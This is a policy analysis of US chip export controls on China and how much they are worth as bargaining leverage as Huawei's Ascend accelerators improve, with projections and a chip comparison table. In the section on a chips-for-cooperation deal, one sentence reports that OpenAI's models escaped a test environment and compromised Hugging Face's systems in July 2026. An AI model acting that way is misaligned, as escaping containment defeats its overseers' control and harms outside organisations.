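# The bargaining value of US chip controls as China builds its own AI accelerators

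## The US chip controls and what could be traded away

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what China can buy for building artificial intelligence. The restrictions cover the specialised processors that train and run AI models, the memory those processors need, and the machines and foreign factories that could produce substitutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and licenses export controls, justified them by citing China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance of its own population. Some people now propose that Washington ease part of the controls in return for Beijing's cooperation on the dangers of advanced AI. How much China would give for that depends on how badly it needs the restricted goods, and it is working hard to reduce that need.

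### What an AI accelerator is

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend 950, is a processor that does a vast number of simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model. They are carried out on a die, a piece of processed silicon at most a few centimetres across, and one finished chip may hold several dies. A die's performance depends heavily on its process node, the generation of the chipmaking process, which has a label such as 7 nm or 5 nm. Dies made on a newer node fit more transistors into the same area and do more computation with the same electricity. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its accelerators but owns no chip factories. It orders the dies from foundries, or contract chipmakers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan.

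Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that a processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle, which wastes money when each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. It cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

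A single accelerator would take too long to train a large model, so operators link thousands of them and split the work. According to CSIS, a leading data centre in late 2024 might have held 100,000 Nvidia chips, and the industry was already discussing sites with a million.

AI developers need computing power both to train models and to run them. Training sets a model's internal parameters from huge quantities of data, and more computing power allows larger models and more experiments. Running the finished model, called inference, takes computation for every answer, so a firm's stock of chips limits how many customers or automated agents it can serve. The two stages need different hardware. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China in late 2023 to fit under US limits, is weak at arithmetic but has strong memory. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note from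 the summer of 2025, that makes it poor for training large models and ideal for running them.

### Four layers of control

The first layer covers finished chips. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for exports to China of accelerators above certain performance levels. It reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse by default. A year later it adjusted the thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries, because chips were reaching China by indirect routes. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary cannot lawfully buy chips that its parent cannot. The controls also cover some chips made outside the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if they were made using US technology, software or tools.

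That rule is also the basis for the second layer, which stops foreign foundries from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred TSMC from manufacturing for Huawei, on the ground that TSMC's factories rely on US equipment. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei got round the ban by using two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to obtain dies for its Ascend accelerators from TSMC. BIS responded in January 2025 by putting the burden of proof on foundries. It feared that designers were misdescribing their chips to foundries, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock*, foundries must now presume that a logic chip at the 16/14 nm node or below is a controlled data-centre chip. A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026,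 leaves foundries fewer ways to rebut that presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also restricts Chinese firms' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.

The third layer of controls, on HBM, came in December 2024. Until then Huawei had bought its HBM from the same suppliers as everyone else, mainly Samsung. The new rule bars sales of advanced HBM to China and to Chinese-owned firms anywhere. In practice, its limit of 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of memory allows only HBM2, which dates from 2016, and even that cannot be sold for use in AI chips. The ban applies only to memory sold separately. An H200 carries HBM3e, a far newer type that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, China cannot buy on its own. A licence to sell the finished chip therefore gives Chinese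 buyers memory that the ban would otherwise block, but it is already attached to an American processor and is of little use to Huawei.

The fourth layer covers the machines that make chips. BIS added it in October 2022 alongside the chip controls, because a ban on buying accelerators achieves little if China can buy the tools to manufacture them, and widened it in 2023 and 2024. BIS bans the sale of tools used only for advanced production to anyone in China. For tools that suit both old and new nodes, it bans sales only to particular factories or for particular uses. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC (China's leading contract chipmaker), Huawei and others had got around this narrower restriction by buying American equipment through shell companies. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, have been unavailable to China since 2019.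 SMIC instead makes 7 nm chips with older deep ultraviolet machines, exposing the same layer several times. This is slower and wastes more silicon, which is one of several limits on Chinese output.

### Who holds each layer

The US can relax or tighten the first layer of controls on its own. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, and Taiwan has no say over US export licences even though TSMC helps make their chips.

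The foundry and HBM layers depend on foreign firms obeying US law. TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three companies that dominate HBM, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American. CSIS expects the foreign firms to comply because they face serious legal and financial risk if the United States catches them breaking the law.

The controls on chipmaking equipment depend most on allied governments. ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron of Japan is a leading supplier of the tools that etch circuits and deposit material. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over foreign tools that contain even one chip made with US equipment, which CSIS reads as broad enough to cover almost any tool in the world. It then exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, mainly Japan and the Netherlands. The arrangement has gaps. Esposito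 and Sergi (2026) report in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and again in 2024. Allied companies also still service the machines they have installed in Chinese factories.

A US negotiator can offer H200s without another government's approval, but offering lithography machines also requires the Dutch government's agreement. A concession on machines is also harder to reverse, because they keep making chips for years after a deal collapses.

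### What Washington has already eased

The United States has been loosening the first layer since 2025, in steps that followed its trade dispute with China:

- **9 April 2025.** BIS sent Nvidia a letter that imposed a licence requirement on the H20 and in effect stopped its sale. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock, according to Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*.
- **July 2025.** Nvidia announced that it would apply for H20 licences again, after assurances from the White House that it would get them.
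- **August 2025.** President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would hand the government 15% of their revenue from the chips in exchange for the licences.
- **8 December 2025.** Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, and of AMD's comparable MI325X, for a 25% fee, as JD Supra records.
- **15 January 2026.** A BIS rule put the H200 policy into effect.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, so officials may still refuse any application. A chip qualifies for this review only if its total processing performance, which combines peak arithmetic speed with the precision of its numbers, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed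 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. Samples from each shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent laboratory headquartered there.

Because of that last condition, chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States before they go to China. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that the government collects a 25% tariff on eligible H200s when they enter. The rule eases licensing only for chips shipped directly from the United States to China. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS still presumes denial for the same chips when they come from another country or change hands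 inside China.

Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted the imports. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the licensed chips.

The United States has already traded away some of its controls in exchange for cash and possibly minerals, but nothing related to AI risk. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, which aim to hold back China's chip industry, from "transactional" ones, which Washington imposes to bargain with, and it found the H20 hard to classify as either. In July 2025 officials claimed for the first time that the April ban on H20 sales had been meant for bargaining all along. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that reversing the ban had secured access to Chinese rare-earth magnets, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such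 exchange. Whichever account is right, Beijing has reason to think that pressure over minerals can loosen chip controls without any concession on AI.

The US still has a good deal to offer. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, the generation after the H200, are still barred, as are advanced HBM, foreign foundry capacity and the best equipment. The US could also loosen the H200 terms by raising the volume cap or lowering the tariff. However, Congress may limit these options. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January 2026, would compel BIS to refuse licences for anything stronger than the H200 and give both chambers 30 days to block other sales. The mood has hardened since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese intelligence link, and GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that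 Congress will attach further export controls to the annual defence bill.

### A chips-for-cooperation deal

In a chips-for-cooperation deal, the United States would ease chip controls and China would accept limits, checks or joint work on AI risk. China's commitments could take several forms, some far more demanding than others. The least demanding is talks, in which officials compare their fears and safeguards. Incident reporting would demand more, since each government would have to tell the other when an AI system had done something dangerous, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Limits on training would go further still, through a ceiling on the computing power used for any one model or an agreement by both countries to slow down together. Verification means letting the other side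 check compliance, for instance by inspecting data centres or counting accelerators.

By the American account, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, since they carry no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. If Beijing will accept such measures without any easing of chip controls, Washington has little reason to ease the controls in exchange for them. To be worthwhile, a chip concession would have to secure training limits and verification.

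China also has the most reason to refuse them. A commentary in the state-run Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, favours incident reporting and joint tests of AI agents but warns that the language of arms control could be a cover for locking in the American lead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) also argues that Beijing will never sign a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual one. The usual proposal is to offer looser restrictions rather than threaten tighter ones, but both approaches work only if China would feel the difference. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that safety talks should be kept separate from the economic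 contest, because Beijing already suspects them of being disguised containment.

Those who accept the linkage still have to decide when to make a deal. The claim under test is that the American offer loses value as Huawei and other Chinese firms make more and better accelerators, because China would concede less for Nvidia's, so a deal must come early or not at all. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, defends the premise that the offer is losing value, arguing that the controls themselves sped up Huawei's Ascend line by driving its production from TSMC to mainland China. The Council on Foreign Relations rejects that premise because it thinks Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* holds that Beijing will subsidise its own chips whatever Washington does, so strict controls have little downside and still slow China's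 AI.

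## How to measure what a chip offer is worth to China

The value of an American chip offer to China depends partly on whether Huawei can catch Nvidia. It also depends on how much computing power China already has and what it would do with more, since a buyer with few accelerators will give more for the next one than a buyer with many.

### A simple model

The following formula is this reference's own illustration:

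**B = V(D + R + X) − V(D + R)**

B is the bargaining value of the offer, the most China would concede to get it. D is the computing power that Chinese firms produce in a year, R is what China obtains by other routes, such as smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and X is the part of the American offer that Beijing will allow into China. V is the worth to China of a given amount of computing power. D + R is China's outside option, what it has without a deal, and B is the value to China of adding X to it.

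X can be much smaller than what Washington offers, as Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports have shown. If Beijing allows no imports, X and B are both zero, however good the chips are.

A deal requires that B exceed what China loses by making the concession, and that the United States gain more from the concession than it loses by supplying X. A bigger offer raises B but also raises the US loss. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would probably give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029, and cited this as a reason not to sell them. That much computing power would also make the offer very attractive to Beijing.

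If B shrinks from year to year, the offer is a wasting asset, meaning that it loses value over time even if its owner does nothing. With X fixed, B shrinks only if computing power has diminishing returns, so that each added chip is worth less than the one before. Without diminishing returns, D and R drop out of the formula. A million chips would then be worth as much to a country with twenty million as to a country with one million, and Huawei's progress would not weaken Washington's bargaining position. A convenient way to represent diminishing returns is to make V a logarithm, so that every doubling of supply has the same value. B then depends only on the proportion by which the offer increases China's supply.

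### Worked figures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, has estimated how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia will ship. It measures this in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic speed. For most chips, it divides the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the H200 as similar to the H100 but with more memory bandwidth. One H200 therefore counts as about one H100e, because the measure doesn't include memory bandwidth.

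By Epoch AI's median estimates, Huawei will make about 0.88 million H100e in 2026. It would make about 1 million in 2028 if it has only Chinese-made HBM, and 12 to 18 million in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. Nvidia will make 23 million in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. The table compares a fixed offer of one million H200s with an offer of 5% of Nvidia's output that year. It assumes that R is zero and, because there is no later estimate, that Nvidia's 2030 output is the same as in 2028.

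| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output (million H100e) | 0.88 | about 1 | 12–18 |
| Fixed offer (million H100e) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Increase over Huawei's output | 114% | 100% | 6–8% |
| 5% of Nvidia's output (million H100e) | 1.15 | 5 | 5 |
| Increase over Huawei's output | 131% | 500% | 28–42% |

The fixed offer loses little of its value by 2028 but nearly all of it by 2030. The 5% offer, which scales with Nvidia's output, becomes almost four times as large relative to Huawei's production before it falls. How far it falls depends partly on the assumption that Nvidia's output stays at its 2028 level. Nvidia's output would have to reach roughly 310 to 470 million H100e in 2030, three to five times the 2028 level, for the 5% offer to add as much relative to Huawei's production as it does in 2026. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's output will more than quadruple between 2026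 and 2028.

The 2026 and 2028 figures for Huawei also differ in scope. The 2026 figure includes chips built with stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, as well as 750,000 chips that use slower, ordinary memory. The 2028 figure excludes both. Counting only chips made with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's lead in 2026 at nearly 200 to one, which implies that Huawei's output is about 0.12 million H100e. The fixed offer adds more than 800% to that output in 2026 and the 5% offer adds nearly 1,000%, and both lose value from then on.

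The larger 2026 figure is the better guide to China's position that year because Huawei has the stockpile. The 2028 figure is probably too low, since some smuggled memory will still get through. Even so, Huawei would have to make about 3.8 million H100e in 2028 for the 5% offer to add no more than it does in 2026. Epoch AI describes a case in which Huawei makes about 11 million H100e in 2028 by smuggling ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers, but calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

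The count covers Huawei alone. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design accelerators and compete with it for Chinese memory. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI computing output at 80%, so the national total for 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100e, and a million H200s would add 91% rather than 114%. Epoch AI expects Huawei to get a smaller share of the leading memory maker's output by 2028. If its rivals used their memory as efficiently as Huawei does, national output that year would be about 1.5 million H100e, and the same million H200s would add about two-thirds. These percentages compare the offer with a single year's production. Chips last several years, so any offer is smaller relative to everything China has already installed.

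Counting chips by memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic speed for much of inference, gives a different trajectory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will ship chips with the combined bandwidth of 0.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, using Chinese HBM. A million H200s would more than quadruple the 2026 figure but increase the 2028 figure by perhaps half. An offer of chips for running models therefore loses value sooner than an offer of chips for training them.

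### How far computing power limits Chinese labs

These percentages matter only if Chinese developers can turn more chips into better models or more customers. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, describes itself as limited by computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that this was the company's biggest constraint and that the gap with the United States came more from a lack of resources than a lack of know-how, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports that its supply of computing power also limits the size of the models it can train.

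Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China*, which draws on minutes of the meeting, reports that DeepSeek put itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American firms, with about a twentieth of their computing power. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series processors, the family that includes the H100 and H200. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives a wider range of six to 18 months for China as a whole.

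Liang was speaking to the backers of a funding round worth more than 50 billion yuan, and a founder who wants money for chips has reason to blame a lack of chips. But DeepSeek had already made the same admission to a technical audience. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on an earlier model, attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" (less computation in training), and DeepSeek promises in it to use more.

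The minutes also give a rough idea of what Nvidia chips are worth to DeepSeek. Liang said a batch of Nvidia servers would pay for itself in about ten months and that DeepSeek would buy as many as it could at a reasonable price, according to HK01's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？*. A firm with that payback is far from the point where extra chips stop being useful. Beijing may value the chips less than DeepSeek does, because it also wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers.

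The evidence from DeepSeek's pricing and service is more mixed. When the company launched its V4 model in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the stronger version as for the lighter one and blamed "constraints in high-end compute", according to a Reuters report carried by Digital Pakistan. It warned that the model would have throughput problems until Huawei's Ascend 950 arrived in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported. A month later DeepSeek made a 75% price cut permanent, which is odd for a firm short of capacity. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) notes that the company did not say whether more Ascend chips explained the cut.

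By the end of June, DeepSeek had announced surcharges for peak hours (Jiang 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). The new prices took effect on 16 August and made use outside those hours 50% cheaper (DeepSeek 2026). In November the company began rationing free use. Some free users hit a daily limit after less than two hours, and DeepSeek cut the maximum text input to about 40,000 characters, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*.

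Any company that gives away a popular product can expect to run short, and demand had also jumped. World Journal's *DeepSeek因算力不足限縮使用 長對話、每日額度雙雙受限* reports that weekly traffic for one DeepSeek model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose ninefold in one week in October. It also reports eight service interruptions since the start of October, yet the model's paid interface was available 99.46% of the time between August and October. The shortage is real, but so far it has mainly affected free users.

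The case against chips as leverage is that Chinese labs can make up for a lack of chips with better methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms and design rather than raw computing power, citing DeepSeek as its example. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the best-known figures. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of processor time on weakened Nvidia H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better H100s and performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Efficiency has continued to improve since then. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when working with very long documents, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token (a unit of text) that its predecessor did and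 10% of the memory for holding the text it has already read.

Efficiency gains reduce the value of the American offer less than this suggests. Better methods get more out of every chip, including the ones on offer. If V is a logarithm, a method that doubles the output of every Chinese chip leaves B unchanged. B falls only if China is close to having enough computing power. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American labs can apply them to far larger stocks of chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese firms' computing resources.

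The current lag fits both accounts, since Chinese labs have stayed close to the leaders with a small fraction of the chips but have not caught up. *DeepSeek-V4* put the company's model three to six months behind the best American ones on reasoning tests, much less than Liang's 12 to 18 months. This may be because test scores measure only part of a company's overall position. At the end of October, according to HK01, the best Chinese model on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points. Among American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57.

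Liang's numbers can roughly convert the table into time. If a twentieth of the computing power leaves a lab 12 to 18 months behind, each doubling is worth about three to four months. The fixed offer would then be worth three to five months of progress in 2026, about the same in 2028, and one or two weeks in 2030. The 5% offer would be worth seven to eleven months in 2028 and one or two months in 2030. This conversion applies one founder's estimate to a whole country and assumes that computing power explains the entire gap. American firms and officials accuse Chinese labs of training on the outputs of American models. If they are right, this copying has hidden some of the effect of having fewer chips.

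### Three yardsticks of decline

A logarithm measures the offer only against what China already has. People who argue about whether American leverage is falling often make other comparisons, and the answer depends on which one they use.

One measure is the ratio of Chinese to American output, which suits anyone who sees AI as a race for first place. The Council on Foreign Relations uses this ratio and estimates, on its most generous assumptions, that Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's figures, based on Chinese HBM alone, instead rise from about 0.5% in 2026 to 1% in 2028, or from 1.4% to 3.2% when measured by memory bandwidth. Huawei remains very far behind in both sets of estimates.

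If Beijing cares about the ratio itself, a million H200s raise it by about four percentage points in 2026 and by one point in 2028. The offer loses three-quarters of its value because Nvidia's output grows, and it would do so even if Huawei's output did not. An offer of 5% of Nvidia's output is always worth five points. By this measure, Huawei's new chips don't affect what an offer is worth, and Washington can keep its leverage by increasing the offer in step with American production.

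Measuring the absolute shortfall gives a different result. Nvidia's output exceeds Huawei's by about 22 million H100e in 2026 and 99 million in 2028. Even in 2030, with Nvidia's output held at its 2028 level, the difference is 82 to 88 million. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly predicts that China's shortage will get worse, because demand for computing power grows exponentially and Chinese production does not. On that view, American chips become more valuable to China over time.

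Nvidia's output is a poor guide to how many chips China would buy. HK01 cites an Epoch AI estimate that six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It also cites Rhodium Group's finding that the industry's cash flow does not yet cover its planned investment. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for chips with income from shopping and advertising, and the state can subsidise the rest, but Chinese firms could not profitably use 99 million H100e.

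The last thing to measure is whether China has enough chips for a given purpose. Once it does, more chips add little, so the offer can lose its value abruptly. China is closest to having enough for running existing models. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu 2026, Global Times) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek announced it had released its software for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek also said its own operations had shown that such platforms can deliver AI services to the highest standard. That statement is about the quality of Huawei's chips, not their number, and DeepSeek had begun rationing free users only two weeks earlier. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs, but they expect it to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or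 even 2027.

The computing power used to train a leading model has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, a training run in 2030 would need about 300 times as much as one in 2026, while Huawei's annual output grows 14 to 20 times in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. Growth in training compute may well slow, since nobody can multiply spending like that for long, but it would have to slow a great deal for Huawei to keep up.

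Chatham House argues that much of the AI contest between the US and China is now about spreading AI through the economy, often with smaller models that do not need the best chips. If Beijing agrees, it could have enough of its own accelerators before 2030, and an offer of H200s would then win few concessions. If Beijing instead wants to train models as strong as America's, it will still be short of computing power in 2030 under every Epoch AI projection.

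## How Chinese accelerators compare with Nvidia's

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance. Chinese buyers also care about the size and speed of a chip's memory, how well thousands of chips work together, and how hard the software is for their engineers to use. Huawei trails Nvidia by very different margins on these points, and it builds larger linked systems than Nvidia does. The H200, a chip from 2024, is the most important comparison for the American offer because Washington still bars the sale of anything newer to China.

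### Specifications

The table gives peak speed in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed but makes the arithmetic less exact. Developers have been moving from 16-bit numbers towards 8-bit and 4-bit ones. Memory size limits how much of a model fits on one chip, and bandwidth is how fast the processor can read that memory.

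Most of the Ascend figures come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's chips, gives exact speeds for the 950. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) gives the memory of the 960, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* provides the figures for the 910C. The Nvidia figures come from Nvidia. Each row describes the best version of the chip.

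| Chip | Peak speed (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 at 16-bit | 128 | 3.2 | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.9 at 8-bit, 1.8 at 4-bit | 128 | 1.6 | early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.0 at 8-bit, 2.0 at 4-bit | 144 | 4.0 | late 2026 |
| Ascend 960 | 2 at 8-bit, 4 at 4-bit | 288 | 9.6 | 2027 (planned) |
| Ascend 970 | 4 at 8-bit, 8 at 4-bit | 288 | 14.4 | 2028 (planned) |
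| Nvidia H100 | 2.0 at 8-bit | 80 | 3.35 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 at 8-bit | 96 | 4.0 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2.0 at 8-bit | 141 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 at 4-bit | 288 | 8 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 at 4-bit | 288 | 22 | late 2026 |

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the 950DT, has about half the H200's arithmetic speed, about the same memory and 83% of the bandwidth. Its successor, the 960, should match the H200's speed and have twice the H200's memory and bandwidth. Huawei had planned to release the 960 at the end of 2027, but in September 2026 its rotating chairman, David Wang, moved the launch forward. One version, the 960DT, should now arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and another, the 960PR, in the third, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. If Huawei keeps to those dates, the H200 will soon have no advantage in these specifications,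 and Chinese firms will want it mainly because they cannot get enough of Huawei's chips.

Nvidia's B300 is more than three times as fast as Huawei's 960, and even the 970 falls short of it in arithmetic speed. A Wall Street Journal article, relayed by Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, also concluded that the chips Huawei is developing are individually weaker than the best Nvidia already sells.

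Huawei met the first date on its roadmap. It promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and put a card built on it, the Atlas 350, on sale on 20 March. But customers can get chips that fall short of the headline figures. Huawei sells the 950DT in three grades, with 36, 32 or 28 of its main computing cores in use. Such grading lets a chipmaker sell dies with a few faulty cores instead of scrapping them. Huawei lists a server with eight 950DTs that together reach 6.43 PFLOPS at 8-bit and hold 768 GB of memory, or 0.8 PFLOPS and 96 GB per chip. That is 22% less speed and a third less memory than the best version.

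### Why the 950 is slower than its predecessor

At 16-bit precision, the 950DT reaches 0.55 PFLOPS and the 950PR 0.49, compared with 0.8 for the older 910C. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed. One 910C therefore counts as 0.8 H100 equivalents, and one 950DT as about 0.5.

Huawei seems to have given up speed in the 950 so that it could make the chip in quantity. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. According to Epoch AI, many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

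Defects fall roughly at random across a silicon wafer, so the share of dies without defects drops exponentially as die area increases. In Epoch AI's example, a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips working would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same calculation, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies. Roughly 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce more than three times as many working ones. Actual yields are probably higher because Huawei can switch off faulty cores, but smaller dies would still have the advantage.

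The 950 recovers part of the loss. It reaches 68% of the 910C's 16-bit speed with 60% of the silicon, and its new 8-bit and 4-bit modes make it faster than the 910C for software that can use them. It can also exchange data with other chips 2.5 times as fast as the 910C can.

Huawei is also short of fast memory, which is why it made two versions. A model answers a query in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches from memory. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Decode depends on fast memory because the model must read its parameters and its stored record of the text so far for every token.

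The 950PR is for prefill and for recommending products and videos. Its memory is cheap and has half the bandwidth of the 910C's. The 950DT, for decode and training, uses the same die with memory 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR's. Huawei says both chips use its own kinds of HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR, because in a purported photograph of the chip the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. It thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper kind used in phones.

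### Claims and tests

Independent tests of Ascend chips are rare, and most performance claims come from Huawei. Huawei advertised the Atlas 350 as 2.87 times as fast as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) points out that nobody can verify this figure, because it refers to 4-bit arithmetic and the H20 has no 4-bit mode. The ratio is similar at 8-bit, where the Atlas 350 reaches 0.80 PFLOPS and the H20 about 0.30.

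The H20 reads its memory nearly three times as fast as the Atlas 350. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relays a gain of up to 60% over the H20 in multimodal generation (producing images or video as well as text), at about 1.5 times the H20's power. The 950PR should beat the H20 at prefill and lose to it at decode. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, which is hard to reconcile with the specifications because the 950PR has less than half the speed and bandwidth of either, though more memory than the H100.

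Assessments of two older chips give reason to discount Huawei's figures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the Ascend 910B with the original 910 and found that better hardware accounted for only 75% of the claimed increase in speed. The 910B had fewer active cores, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the 910C reaches 60% of an H100's inference performance, according to a news report that *Ascend 910* cites. On paper the 910C has 81% of the H100's 16-bit speed and 96% of its bandwidth, so it delivered at least a quarter less than its specifications suggest. Immature software is a likely reason.

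### Why the gap widens on paper

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 is about seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4-bit precision (13.5 PFLOPS versus 2), and that the gap will reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The 2027 figure matches the ratio of Rubin's 35 PFLOPS to the Ascend 950's 2. Huawei aims to double its speed with each generation, but Nvidia's Rubin is 2.6 times as fast as the B300.

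Epoch AI made the comparison when Huawei still planned the 960 for the end of 2027. With the 960DT on sale from the first quarter of that year, the 2027 ratio would be about nine. It might shrink in 2028, because Epoch AI's central estimate for Nvidia's next step, Rubin Ultra, is 38 PFLOPS, less than five times the planned speed of the 970. The smaller ratio would last only until the arrival of Feynman, the generation after Rubin, which Nvidia also expects to ship in 2028.

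Huawei's lag behind Nvidia is steadier when measured in years than as a performance ratio. Huawei's Ascend 970 will be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

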